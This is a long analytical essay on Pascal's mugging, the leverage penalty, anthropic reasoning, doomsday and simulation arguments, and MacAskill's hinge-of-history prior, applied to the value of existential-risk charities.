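Yudkowsky thinks you can get the 226 bits by looking around the room and consulting your memories. If there are 10⁸⁰ centuries of life over the history of the universe, nearly all of them belong to later beings, most of whom would not have organic bodies or remember growing up on a planet with seven billion people. Only about 10¹¹ of those centuries contain experiences like yours. So if things are as they seem, having such experiences identifies you as an Earthling.

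He added that the eyes send the brain about a megabit of data every second, implying that 226 bits is trivial by comparison. One commenter correctly objected that bits of sensory data are not bits of evidence. An hour of watching static delivers a great deal of data but no evidence about who you are, because an Earthling and a distant descendant would be equally likely to see it. In principle, a single bit could be overwhelming evidence if one hypothesis made it almost impossible. The strength of the evidence depends on how often somebody who is not an Earthling would have the same experiences.

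You can be confident that you live on Earth now only if later lives almost never contain experiences that you couldn't distinguish from your own. If a fraction *f* of the later life-centuries contain such experiences, there are *f* × 10⁸⁰ mistaken cases alongside 10¹¹ genuine ones. At *f* = 10⁻⁶⁹, the two groups are the same size and you have an even chance of being an Earthling. At 10⁻⁷¹, your chance is 99%. But at 10⁻⁶⁰, which is still a tiny fraction, the mistaken cases outnumber the genuine ones by a billion to one.

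*f* is probably small enough for mistakes that happen by pure chance. A mind that hallucinates at random would match your surroundings in 300 independent yes-or-no details about once in 2³⁰⁰ tries, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, so you wouldn't expect a single match among 10⁸⁰ attempts. Any furnished room has far more than 300 details. But descendants who simulated their ancestors could copy the details deliberately. Step 4 therefore depends on there being few such simulations, a condition Yudkowsky included when he presented it.

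The same reasoning gives a different answer for the mugger. Suppose he offers to save a googolplex of people, and only 1 in 10 to the power of 10²⁶ of them hallucinates your evening in the alley. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and subtracting 10²⁶ from that exponent makes no noticeable difference. Roughly a googolplex of people would still wrongly believe they were in your position, so you should conclude that you are one of them.

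A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* found a way around this limit. In the commenter's example, the universe is too small for minds to form by chance, but somebody has built computers of unlimited power and uses them to simulate any number of happy lives. Everyone in the simulations sees a label that reads "you are in a hypercomputer simulation". If there are a googolplex of simulated people and you see no label, then just by opening your eyes you have gained evidence of a googolplex to one that you are outside the simulations.

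Yudkowsky first accepted this, reasoning that a vast likelihood ratio justifies a vast update. The commenter replied that almost any action would then have a cosmically large expected payoff, because you can't rule out living in such a universe. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a problem he hadn't considered. The problem is serious for the penalty as a defence against muggers, because a mugger could say that all the people he will save have labels. It weakens the Earthling argument less, because that argument doesn't need a world where nobody ever hallucinates. With 10⁸⁰ life-centuries, ordinary rates of random error are low enough.

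### Is 166 bits a lot?

Yudkowsky had made a shorter version of the argument two months earlier, in a comment on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. The post replied to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wanted donors to prefer charities whose high estimates rested on several independent lines of inquiry. Yudkowsky wrote that if a scenario has you affecting 10⁵⁰ lives, "just 166 bits of evidence" can overcome the penalty.

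Another reader "boggled slightly" at this, replying that 166 completely independent bits is a lot for a novel argument and that "just" was a strange word. Independence matters because you can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence is still informative once you know the others. Ten experts who all got their opinion from the same book provide little more evidence than one. An argument that favours a conclusion by ten to one supplies 3.3 bits, so 166 bits would take fifty such independent arguments, which hardly any conclusion about the future has.

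Yudkowsky agreed that the word was strange and said he might have been thinking about large numbers too much. He meant that 166 bits of evidence is attainable in principle, whereas no amount of evidence could convince you that you had power over 3↑↑↑3 lives. He compared that with a prior that penalised hypotheses for the computing time they need, which would make quantum mechanics impossible to believe whatever the experiments showed.

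He also warned against being sceptical of only one side of the calculation. If you accept a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ without question, but discount all the evidence because people are often overconfident or deluded, you will never change your mind. People have gone mad and imagined less likely things in far fewer than 10⁵⁰ tries. But if you trust human reasoning so little, you should also suspect that somebody has miscalculated the 10⁻⁵⁰, and that the true prior is higher.

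This is a good reason not to apply scepticism selectively, but doubts about the prior can't replace evidence about the charity. The Earthling argument is a better answer to the reader because it shows where most of the bits of the penalty could come from. Using simple fractions, about 130 of the 166 bits come from being one of 10¹¹ Earthlings in a future of 10⁵⁰ lives. The other 37 come from being the *only* Earthling on whom it all depends. If 10⁴ people share the responsibility, those 37 bits fall to 23. The novel argument then has to provide as much evidence as about seven independent ten-to-one arguments, instead of fifty. That is still demanding, but people sometimes have that much evidence for surprising conclusions.

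*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a discussion on the EA Forum, takes a much harder line against muggers, favouring extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. But it also accepts that evidence could shift a prior weighted heavily against large effects, and that such priors can leave some long-shot gambles worth taking.

### An Earthling without a vast future

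You can be certain that you are an Earthling and still be wrong about how much depends on Earthlings. Your surroundings would look the same if less depended on them, either because humanity was going to die out next century whatever anyone did or because other galaxies were permanently out of reach.

One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* asked why being an Earthling should be enough evidence for everything else, and mentioned the Great Filter. This is Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Nobody has seen such a civilisation, so at least one step must be very hard. If the hard step is still ahead of us, a vast future is unlikely however well we behave.

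The improbable claim is that an enormous amount of future life depends on the people of early Earth, and that you are one of them. If the first part is true, you can confirm the second by looking around you. But looking around doesn't support the first part, which needs evidence from astronomy about what is within reach, from engineering about whether anyone could get there, and about humanity's chances of surviving long enough to try. Our early position may even be evidence *against* a vast future. In the exchange about the floating labels, Yudkowsky suspected that updates of this size would lead to "Doomsday type arguments", which infer from our early place in history that humanity won't last long.

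So step 4 doesn't show that we have overwhelming evidence of leverage, but a more modest conclusion still holds. Suppose a donor, after considering all the relevant evidence, thinks there is a 10% chance of a vast future that depends on Earthlings. She shouldn't then multiply that 10% by 10⁻⁶⁸ on the grounds that it would be such a coincidence for *her* to be one of those Earthlings. She already knows that she lives on Earth. The 10% might be too high, and our early position might be one reason, but that is a question about humanity's future and not about the donor.

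Step 6 also holds, at least as a requirement of consistency. The part of the improbability that comes from living on Earth now applies equally to a diplomat who averts a nuclear war, even if he has never heard of existential risk and only wants to save his own country. If the size of the future is a reason to disbelieve that a charity could affect it, it is equally a reason to disbelieve that the diplomat could. Yet few people who find the charity's claims grandiose would say the same of the claim that the diplomat could affect the future.

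### The donation button

Yudkowsky treated the last 23 bits much like the first 226. He argued that unless many Earthlings are hallucinating going to a donation page and clicking the PayPal button, that experience is enough to identify you as one of the 10⁴ people donating to an existential-risk charity. But he had introduced the 10⁴ as people who contribute a major amount to a project that "ends up actually saving the galaxies", and clicking the button doesn't put you in that group.

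Suppose there are a hundred existential-risk charities, each with 10⁴ major contributors, and exactly one charity will make the difference between survival and extinction. A bank statement showing a large gift to one of these charities identifies you as one of a million contributors among 10¹¹ Earthlings, which is about 17 bits of information. Showing that you chose the decisive charity would take about 7 more bits. The statement doesn't provide them, because donors to the other ninety-nine charities have similar statements, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1.

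It is also generous to assume that one of the charities will make the difference. If there is only a one in a thousand chance that any of them will, your chance of having backed the right one starts at 1 in 100,000. To raise it, you need evidence about the charity itself, for example about whether the danger is real, whether this work would reduce it, and whether somebody else would have done the work anyway. That evidence takes longer to gather than coin flips or glances around a room, because nobody can rerun the century with and without the charity and compare the results.

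A sceptic might say that many people believe they are saving the world, that nearly all of them are wrong, and that a donor should assume she is too. Yudkowsky objected that if you start with a prior of one in a million and dismiss all evidence because deluded people also think they have evidence, you can never conclude that you are right, even if you are. By that reasoning, you should also doubt that you are an Earthling. He is right that a donor can belong to a group whose members are nearly all wrong and still be right herself, but to show that she is an exception, she needs evidence that the deluded members lack. The comparison with being an Earthling is therefore weaker than it looks, because almost none of them have false memories of living on Earth, whereas many have sincere convictions, detailed plans and records of their donations.

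Yudkowsky also thought that anyone who finds themselves on Earth at such a time should expect to be surrounded by opportunities to affect enormous numbers of beings. This is true on average, since if 10⁸⁰ life-centuries depend on 10¹¹ people, the average share is 10⁶⁹ each. But we can't tell from an average who has the influence or how they could use it. A few hundred officials and engineers might hold nearly all of it, or the most important acts might be ones that nobody recognises as important. So even if people on Earth have extraordinary leverage as a group, that alone gives a donor no reason to think that a particular charity offers her any.

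The donor's own part of the penalty, unlike the mugger's, is still small enough for ordinary evidence to overcome. The prior of one in ten million applies to an Earthling about whom you know nothing, not to someone who has studied a charity's work and found good reasons to think it effective.

The Earthling argument can't provide those reasons, because it applies equally to every scheme for saving humanity. One commenter observed that if astronomers found an asteroid with even a minute chance of hitting Earth, we would give money to space agencies but not to cold fusion crackpots. Both appeals would concern the same future, and the people making them would be equally certain that they were Earthlings, but astronomers can measure the asteroid's orbit and let others check it.

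## Does our early position suggest a short future, or a simulation?

The Earthling argument assumes a vast future. If 10⁸⁰ centuries of life are still to come, experiences like yours are extremely rare, and having them shows that you live near the beginning. But if humanity dies out soon, such experiences aren't rare, because nearly everyone who ever lives will have them. So the evidence that you live early may also be evidence that little life will come after you. Whether it is depends on how you should reason about your place among all observers, which philosophers call anthropic reasoning.

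### Two ways of counting yourself

Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the standard book on the subject, starts from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. That class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself. Bostrom later replaced whole observers with moments of their lives, as the review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains.

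The chapter *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* shows why scientists need a rule of this kind. Cosmologists have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, somebody would get that reading even if the true figure were 3.1, because chance would occasionally produce a deluded brain. The fact that somebody measured 2.7 is therefore no evidence for either figure. But the fact that we measured it is strong evidence for 2.7 if we can treat ourselves as random observers, because nearly all observers who take the measurement will get the true value. The Earthling argument relies on the same assumption to justify ignoring the few later minds that hallucinate a room on Earth.

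The main rival is the self-indication assumption, or SIA. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) defines it as reasoning as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who *might* exist, given what you know. A world with a hundred times as many observers therefore starts with a hundred times the weight.

An example that goes back to Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of these rooms. Under SSA, you consider heads and tails equally likely until you see your room number. If it is 7, the odds become 100 to 1 for heads, because your chance of being in room 7 was 1 in 10 on heads and 1 in 1,000 on tails. Under SIA, you start at 100 to 1 for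 tails, because a hundred times as many people would exist, and seeing the room number brings the odds back to even.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter applied the first kind of reasoning to the whole human race. Ken Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002) credits them with the doomsday argument and two others with finding similar versions independently. Your place in the order of human births is like the room number, and it is much less surprising if few humans will ever live.

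Suppose, for example, that you give even odds to two hypotheses. On one, humanity ends early, after 10¹¹ life-centuries, whatever anyone does. On the other, there will be 10⁸⁰ life-centuries. You are certain to be among the first 10¹¹ if humanity ends early, but if the future is vast, a random observer has a 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of being that early. Under SSA, finding yourself on Earth now therefore shifts the odds towards the early end by a factor of 10⁶⁹, or about 229 bits. It took almost the same number of bits to establish that you were an Earthling, and the evidence that overcame the leverage penalty in the last section now counts against the vast future.

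The expected stakes are then 10⁻⁶⁹ × 10⁸⁰, or 10¹¹ life-centuries. This is still more than ten times the life that the 8 billion people now alive have left. But the size of the future cancels out, as it did with the mugger, so a larger future would give the same answer. A billion dollars given to a health charity could save 200,000 lives, or 200,000 life-centuries if each life counts as a century. To match that, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction would have to cut the risk by 1 in 500,000. Some charities might manage that, but they would have to show it, and they could no longer rely on the stakes to make up for a minute chance of success.

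The illustration assumes that nobody can avert the early end, but the doomsday argument is only about how many people will live. A high chance of extinction may be a reason to try harder to prevent it, and isn't a reason against trying.

The argument also depends on the reference class. If you count yourself only among humans who live before any spread into space, then everyone in the class is early on both hypotheses, and being early is not evidence for either. Bostrom thought this dependence made the doomsday argument unreliable. The best reply is that all reasoning from frequencies has to group cases somehow, and we seldom have a neat justification for the grouping. But we usually have some independent check on the grouping, which we lack here.

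SIA removes the problem more directly. In the illustration, the vast future contains 10⁶⁹ times as many observers, so SIA gives it 10⁶⁹ times the weight, and learning that you are early cancels that extra weight. Olum showed that this works for any two population sizes. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its number of observers, then by the chance of being a particular one of them, leaves the original odds unchanged.

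Bostrom objects to SIA with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Most people think this is absurd, though some defenders of SIA accept it. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, rejected SIA and concluded that anyone who wants to avoid the doomsday argument needs a different response to it.

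Another drawback of SIA is that it cancels the leverage penalty for muggers too. SIA gives a world in which the mugger can save a googolplex people about a googolplex times the starting weight, but the chance of being the one person he approaches is one in a googolplex. These factors cancel, leaving only the complexity penalty, which is far too weak to justify refusing the mugger. So a donor can't use SIA to defend the charity and then use the leverage penalty to refuse the mugger. A critic who applies the penalty to the charity is reasoning in the manner of SSA, and should either accept the doomsday argument as well or explain why not.

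### Are we too important to survive?

Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) bases a new doomsday argument on importance instead of birth order. Mogensen counts you as important if something you could do would make a large expected difference, good or bad, to the total value of history. Somebody who could have lowered the risk of extinction is important even if they tried and failed, or never tried.

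The argument starts from the premise that, before looking at any evidence, you should think it very unlikely that you are among the most important people who will ever live. Its second premise, which comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that we live in a "time of perils". For the first time, a species on Earth can destroy itself, and it may soon be able to protect itself by spreading to other planets. If this period lasts a few centuries and either extinction or lasting safety follows, nobody born later will have as much influence as we have. (The philosopher William MacAskill has used SSA to question whether we are that influential.)

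The people of this period will be nearly a tenth of everyone who ever lives if humanity dies out, but a minute fraction if it survives. Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that humanity's total is 100 billion if it dies out and 100 trillion if it survives. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), your chance of being one of the important 10 billion is 1 in 10 in the first case and 1 in 10,000 in the second. Someone who was 95% confident of survival should lower that to about 2% on learning that they are one of the 10 billion.

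So far this argument has the same structure as the older one, and SIA should cancel it in the same way. Mogensen accepts both SSA and SIA but denies that it does. SIA gives the long future a thousandfold boost. You then notice that you are here now, at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether or not humanity survives. Under SSA, that cancels the boost, since you are a thousand times less likely to be that person in a population a thousand times as large. Learning your birth rank adds nothing, because anyone at that place and time must be one of the first 100 billion people. According to Mogensen, learning that you are important does add something, because you couldn't have deduced it from being here now, and there is no second boost to cancel it.

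Mogensen's own figures contradict that last step. Suppose you know only that you are one of the first 100 billion people. Whether humanity dies out or survives, 10 billion of those people live in the time of perils, so your chance of being important is one in ten. Discovering that you are important gives you new information, but the discovery is equally likely on both hypotheses, so it shouldn't change their odds. The new argument therefore works under SSA alone and fails when you add SIA, which makes it no stronger than the old one.

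Mogensen also considered which other beliefs we could give up to avoid predicting an early end. Supposing that extinction risk stays high forever would hardly help, because at 15% a century humanity would more likely than not be gone within 450 years. Another option is to suppose that the risk falls and then rises again when the stars burn out. Our level of risk would then be ordinary, but our importance would still be unusual, because people living at that later time would have far less future left to save.

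The option that works is to conclude that we have almost no influence over today's risks. Mogensen leaned towards this view but said he didn't know what it implied for our priorities. In *Summary*, Harris presents the choice as one between a very high chance of extinction and an inability to affect it. Only the inability is clearly bad for existential-risk charities, and we can investigate it case by case. For example, people who track asteroids do have some influence over whether one hits us.

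### A barrier ahead

Having escaped one doomsday argument through SIA, a donor meets another. Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, combined SIA with Hanson's Great Filter.

Suppose that one planet in 10 billion eventually produces a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, which would explain why we see none. The main barrier could come early, so that only one planet in 10 billion reaches our stage but nearly all civilisations that reach it go on to spread. Or it could come late, so that one planet in ten reaches our stage but only one civilisation in a billion goes on to spread. The second possibility implies a billion times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to the first by a billion. Under SIA, you should therefore expect a late barrier even if you had thought one very improbable.

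Hanson accepted the argument in his response, *Very Bad News*. He "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk and became keener to build refuges where people could survive a catastrophe. Grace later applied three anthropic principles to the filter in a thesis whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015). She found that two of them reliably imply a higher risk of extinction than we would otherwise think. The third, SSA, does so only under some assumptions.

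An early reply on LessWrong, *SIA won't doom you*, objected that Grace's model ignored time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and any estimate of the filter has to allow for how long other civilisations have had to appear and spread. That matters if many of them could be at our stage without having had time to go further. But if civilisations are common now, they probably were a million years ago too, and one of them should have reached us unless something stopped it. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised a different objection, which was later withdrawn.

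A stronger reply is that SIA applies to simulated people as well as people on real planets. Drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu pointed out in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that a civilisation spread across galaxies could run enormous numbers of computer simulations of people like us. If these outnumbered the people on unsuccessful planets by a trillion to one, SIA would favour a universe with successful civilisations by a trillion to one. Under SIA, we should then expect to be in a simulation, and we would learn little about where the real filter lies. Xu and Shulman didn't endorse SIA, but they argued that anyone who follows it to Grace's conclusion has no good reason to stop there.

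Even without simulations, Grace's argument lowers the charity's expected value less than the doomsday argument under SSA does. If the chance of getting past the barrier is one in a billion, the expected number of life-centuries falls from 10⁸⁰ to 10⁷¹. This discount depends on the number of planets and doesn't grow with the size of the future.

### Could the vast future be an illusion?

Kaas looked for ways that someone who sees an apparently vast future depending on their own century might be mistaken, and *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* lists only a few. We might be living in a simulation that our descendants run of their ancestors, in which case each simulated Earth can affect only a small part of what happens. Travel between the stars might be impossible for reasons we don't yet understand, or some future technology might make extinction almost inevitable.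 As a last resort, we might be insane in some unspecified way, although that would undermine the rest of our reasoning too. Kaas thought it odd to have to turn to such explanations, and asked sceptics how much they would discount the future for each.

People have examined the possibility of a simulation most closely, because of an argument by Bostrom. He reasoned that at least one of three things must be true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, those that survive hardly ever run them, or we are almost certainly in one.

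The table adds a third hypothesis to the earlier illustration. Under this hypothesis, the future is vast and one in a million of its life-centuries (an invented figure) is lived in simulations of early Earth. Under SSA, you weight each hypothesis by the *share* of life-centuries that contain experiences like yours, and under SIA by their *number*.

| Hypothesis | Share with experiences like yours (SSA) | Number with experiences like yours (SIA) |
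|---|---|---|
| Early end after 10¹¹ life-centuries | 1 | 10¹¹ |
| Vast future, no simulations | 10⁻⁶⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Vast future, one in a million simulated | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷⁴ |

If all three hypotheses start with equal odds, an early end is the most likely under SSA, and the simulations are a million times less likely. Under SIA, the simulations are by far the most likely. The ordinary picture, in which we are real people at the start of a vast future without simulations, is only as likely as an early end under SIA, and far less likely than either alternative under SSA.

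This helps to explain two remarks by Yudkowsky that seem to conflict. In March 2013, commenting on Kaas's post, he wrote that once you have moderate evidence for an existential-risk charity, the leverage penalty makes it most likely that you are in an ancestor simulation. He took this as a reason to make life pleasant in whichever part of history the simulators run most often, not as a reason to doubt that the charity's work would reduce the risk. He suggested that a truly effective charity should pay for nicer rooms and better meals at decision theory conferences, or persuade people who have already led very happy lives to take up decision theory. He added that Karnofsky would probably not endorse this.

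In *Pascal's Muggle*, published in May, he wrote that the penalty "doesn't interact much" with the simulation hypothesis. If you believe there are 10²⁰ simulated versions of your evening for every real one, your probable leverage is 10²⁰ times smaller, though perhaps still large. But you can't use the penalty to decide whether to believe that.

The difference is whether your experiences count as evidence about simulations. In May he mentioned that question in parentheses and set it aside as separate, but in March he had in effect answered it. The table supports the March answer for the two futures it compared, since both rules favour the vast future with simulations over the one without by a factor of 10⁶³. But the March comment left out early extinction, which SSA favours over both. If the penalty is a form of SSA, the most likely conclusion is an ordinary early extinction.

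### Tomasik's calculation

If we might be in a simulation, helping people alive now is more valuable relative to helping the distant future. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Brian Tomasik (2016) tried to calculate how much more. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, including that of wild animals, and compares near-term help with efforts to improve the far future in general.

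Most simulations of our time are probably short, because one long simulation takes as much computing power as many short ones. So an action aimed at the far future matters only if we are on a real Earth. An action that helps people or animals this decade also matters in a simulation, as long as the simulation includes them and lasts long enough.

Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount in the far future of an average civilisation. Let F be the fraction of N that goes into detailed simulations of planets at our stage. For every real Earth there are then NF/E simulated ones. If you and all your simulated copies make the same choice, near-term help affects E on the real Earth and NF in the simulations, which makes E + NF altogether. Far-future help affects N once. Tomasik multiplies that by T, for how much more each unit of experience may matter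 in the future, and by D, a discount for how hard the future is to influence. Dividing the second total by the first gives:

far-future value ÷ near-term value = T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

Tomasik guesses that T is 10,000, because some future minds might feel things far more intensely than we do. He puts D at 1 in 1,000, with a factor of ten for not knowing whether an action will help or harm and a factor of a hundred because later generations may undo it. He puts F at one in a million and E/N at perhaps 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to affect their sum. The result is 10⁷, so work on the far future is still ten million times as valuable as work on the near term. With no simulations, the same figures would give 10³¹.

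The ratio can never exceed T × D ÷ F, however large the future is, because a bigger future contains proportionally more simulations of us, which raises the value of near-term help just as fast. Tomasik derived this formula both by using SSA to find the chance of being on a real Earth and by adding up the effects of all the copies without asking which one you are.

You don't have to be confident that we are in a simulation. If there is only a 1% chance that F is near one in a million, the ratio rises about a hundredfold, to 10⁹. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom put the simulation hypothesis at around 20%, which gives 5 × 10⁷ by the same rough rule. In *Simulation expectation*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2021) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but denies the usual assumption that finding many simulations, or running them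 ourselves, would have to make this more likely.

F is the least certain number in the calculation. Tomasik allows that it might be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody has evidence about how distant civilisations would use their computers. The ratio is 10¹⁶ if F is 10⁻¹⁵ but only 10 if F is 1, which is small enough for ordinary differences between charities to reverse the ranking. D might also be larger for preventing extinction than for trying to shape future values, because later generations can't undo humanity's survival the way they can abandon its ideals.

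### Choosing a policy

Tomasik's second method belongs to a family of views known as updateless. On these views, you ask which policy would be best if everyone in your situation followed it, and you give each possible world the probability that an outsider would give it. You don't first work out which of several indistinguishable people you are, so the method doesn't require a probability of being on the real Earth.

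Armstrong developed a version called anthropic decision theory. In one example, one copy of a person wakes up if a fair coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails. Each copy may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Someone who cares about everyone's total gain should pay up to 67 pence, because tails doubles both the cost and the prize. Someone who cares about the *average* gain should pay only up to 50 pence. The first acts like a believer in SIA and the second like a believer in SSA, but the difference comes from their values, since neither has assigned a probability to being any particular copy.

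Armstrong's treatment of the doomsday argument uses two coupons that each pay £1. One pays if a certain event saves humanity, and the other pays if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. A person who cares about total welfare is indifferent between them. One who cares about average welfare prefers the unrelated coupon, because a pound raises the average less when there are more people. Armstrong concludes that this preference, which looks like a fear of doom, comes from caring about averages, and that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the objective risks warrant.

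The same reasoning removes most of the leverage penalty for donors who want to do the most good in total, as the usual case for existential-risk charities assumes. In the first illustration, there are 10¹¹ Earthlings on either hypothesis. A policy of supporting a good charity costs them the same in both worlds and produces its benefit in the vast one, which still has a probability of one half, so the factor of 10⁻⁶⁹ doesn't enter the calculation.

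Some of the penalty returns if many people would follow the policy without achieving anything, as happened with the copies of you who meet ordinary liars in the alley. Kaas described the general choice as one between trying to get more value from controlling things that probably exist many times over and trying to get it from a tiny chance of controlling the whole future.

Suppose a donor gives $5,000 to an existential-risk charity instead of a health charity that would have used it to save a life. If one in a million of the future's 10⁸⁰ life-centuries is a simulation of early Earth, there are 10⁶³ simulated donors for every real one. If the simulated donors all make the same choice, and their simulations include the people whom the health charity would have saved, 10⁶³ more people die. To make up for those deaths, the real gift has to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁷. A charity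 that lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million for a billion dollars would achieve 5,000 times the required reduction with the donor's $5,000.

If the simulations take up one in a hundred life-centuries instead of one in a million, the gift has to lower the risk by 1 in 10¹³, and the health charity is better by a factor of two. A larger future wouldn't change either result, because the number of simulated donors would grow with it.

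## Is it too unlikely that this is the most influential time?

Academic philosophy has an argument similar to the leverage penalty. In 2011 the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning that humanity would have to get through its most dangerous and decisive period in the next few centuries. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, argued against a version of this claim in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and a 2020 paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, which came out in a book on Parfit in 2022. MacAskill agrees with Bostrom that most of what matters lies in the distant future, but he thinks it very unlikely that people alive now can do more about it than anyone else.

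Two views of history support Parfit's claim. One is Sagan's time of perils, which ends in extinction or lasting safety. The other is what MacAskill calls value lock-in, a view he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It holds that somebody will soon invent a technology, most likely an AI far more intelligent than any human, that lets whoever controls it set civilisation's values permanently.

### What counts as influence

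MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person could do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, counts as highly influential even if they never tried. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole of history but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential. He also applies the measure to individuals, because a farmer in the Central African Republic can't reach the opportunities open to a rich donor.

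MacAskill tests the claim that you and I are among the most influential people (say, the top million) in a civilisation with an astronomical number of members. Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries. MacAskill narrowed it to people alive today because he wanted to know whether donors should spend their money now or save it for someone to use later.

### The prior and the evidence

The prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which your chance of being among the top *m* people in any respect is *m* divided by the population. For example, a random person in Scotland has a 1 in 54,000 chance of being among its 100 funniest people. MacAskill estimates that there will be a trillion trillion (10²⁴) future people if humans settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. The prior chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion (10¹⁸),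 or about 60 bits.

In its simplest form, the counting argument behind the leverage penalty gives the same number. If a million people share responsibility for 10²⁴ lives, they are 10⁻¹⁸ of the population. But a ranking doesn't measure how much influence anyone has, since somebody has to be the most influential person in history even if nobody ever affects more than a few neighbours. MacAskill's prior therefore shrinks with the number of people who will ever live, whereas the leverage penalty depends on the number whose fate depends on you.

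We often accept things that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, the same as Yudkowsky's prior for being an Earthling, yet you believe the order as soon as you see the cards. But if they come out in perfect sequence by suit, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy" because another explanation predicts it and isn't wildly improbable. If we seem to be living at the hinge of history, the other explanation is that we have reasoned badly.

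He thinks we could overestimate how influential our own time is because events around us are more vivid than those of other centuries, and because people who want more done about extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. The statesman Li Si made a similar claim about his own time more than 2,000 years ago, when he urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

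MacAskill doubts that the evidence is strong enough to overcome the prior. Even if only 100 trillion people are to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to raise that to 1 in 10. He estimates that a randomised trial with a result just significant at the usual 5% level has a ratio of about 3, and notes that statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive". The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in are informal arguments about the future, and he sees no reason to trust them much more than a well-run trial.

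The 2019 post reaches a similar figure with a different argument. Suppose that anyone living at the most influential time would see strong signs of it, but that people in one out of a hundred other centuries would see such signs too. Early Christians might have, as might people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which is far too small to overcome the low prior.

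Yet MacAskill ended up putting the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he described as very made-up and unstable. He had taken into account several ways in which our time is clearly unusual, such as its rapid economic growth. One critic found it odd that the prior could vary over many orders of magnitude while the posterior, the probability after considering the evidence, hardly changed. If the prior were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁸, the same evidence should give a posterior roughly 10,000 times smaller. MacAskill probably judged the question as a whole, and the formal prior had little effect on his estimate.

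A probability of 0.1% is also much more favourable to existential-risk charities than 10⁻¹⁸. MacAskill himself wrote that even a small chance that we live at a time of unusually high extinction risk might make work on that risk better, in expectation, than helping people in the short run.

### Averaging over short and long futures

MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, pointed out that if we *knew* we lived at the hinge in this sense, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because we would know it wasn't going to happen soon. Parfit meant nearly the opposite. He thought the hinge was important because humanity might not survive it.

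Mogensen repairs the argument by saying that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for a serious chance of early extinction. But dividing 1 by that expected number would give the wrong prior. MacAskill's original post made a similar mistake with centuries. It gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes an expected million centuries, and concluded that the prior for this century being the most influential was 1 in a million. He corrected the passage in March 2020 to say that the prior should be 1 in *n* conditional on civilisation lasting *n* centuries.

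The correct calculation averages over the possible futures. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions and including those now alive. If N turns out to be *n*, your chance of being in the most influential million is 1/*n*. Adding up the possibilities gives:

prior = Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(N = *n*) = E(1/N)

This is the average of the reciprocals, E(1/N), not the reciprocal of the average, 1/E(N), and the two can differ enormously. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. In the table, the remaining 90% goes to MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ people.

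| Future | Probability | N, in millions | Contribution to E(N) | Contribution to E(1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 10% | 7,700 | 770 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10²⁴ people to come | 90% | 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The correct prior is 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the reciprocal of the expected population, about 10⁻¹⁸. They differ because the long future accounts for nearly all of the expected population but almost none of the prior, which comes mainly from the short future.

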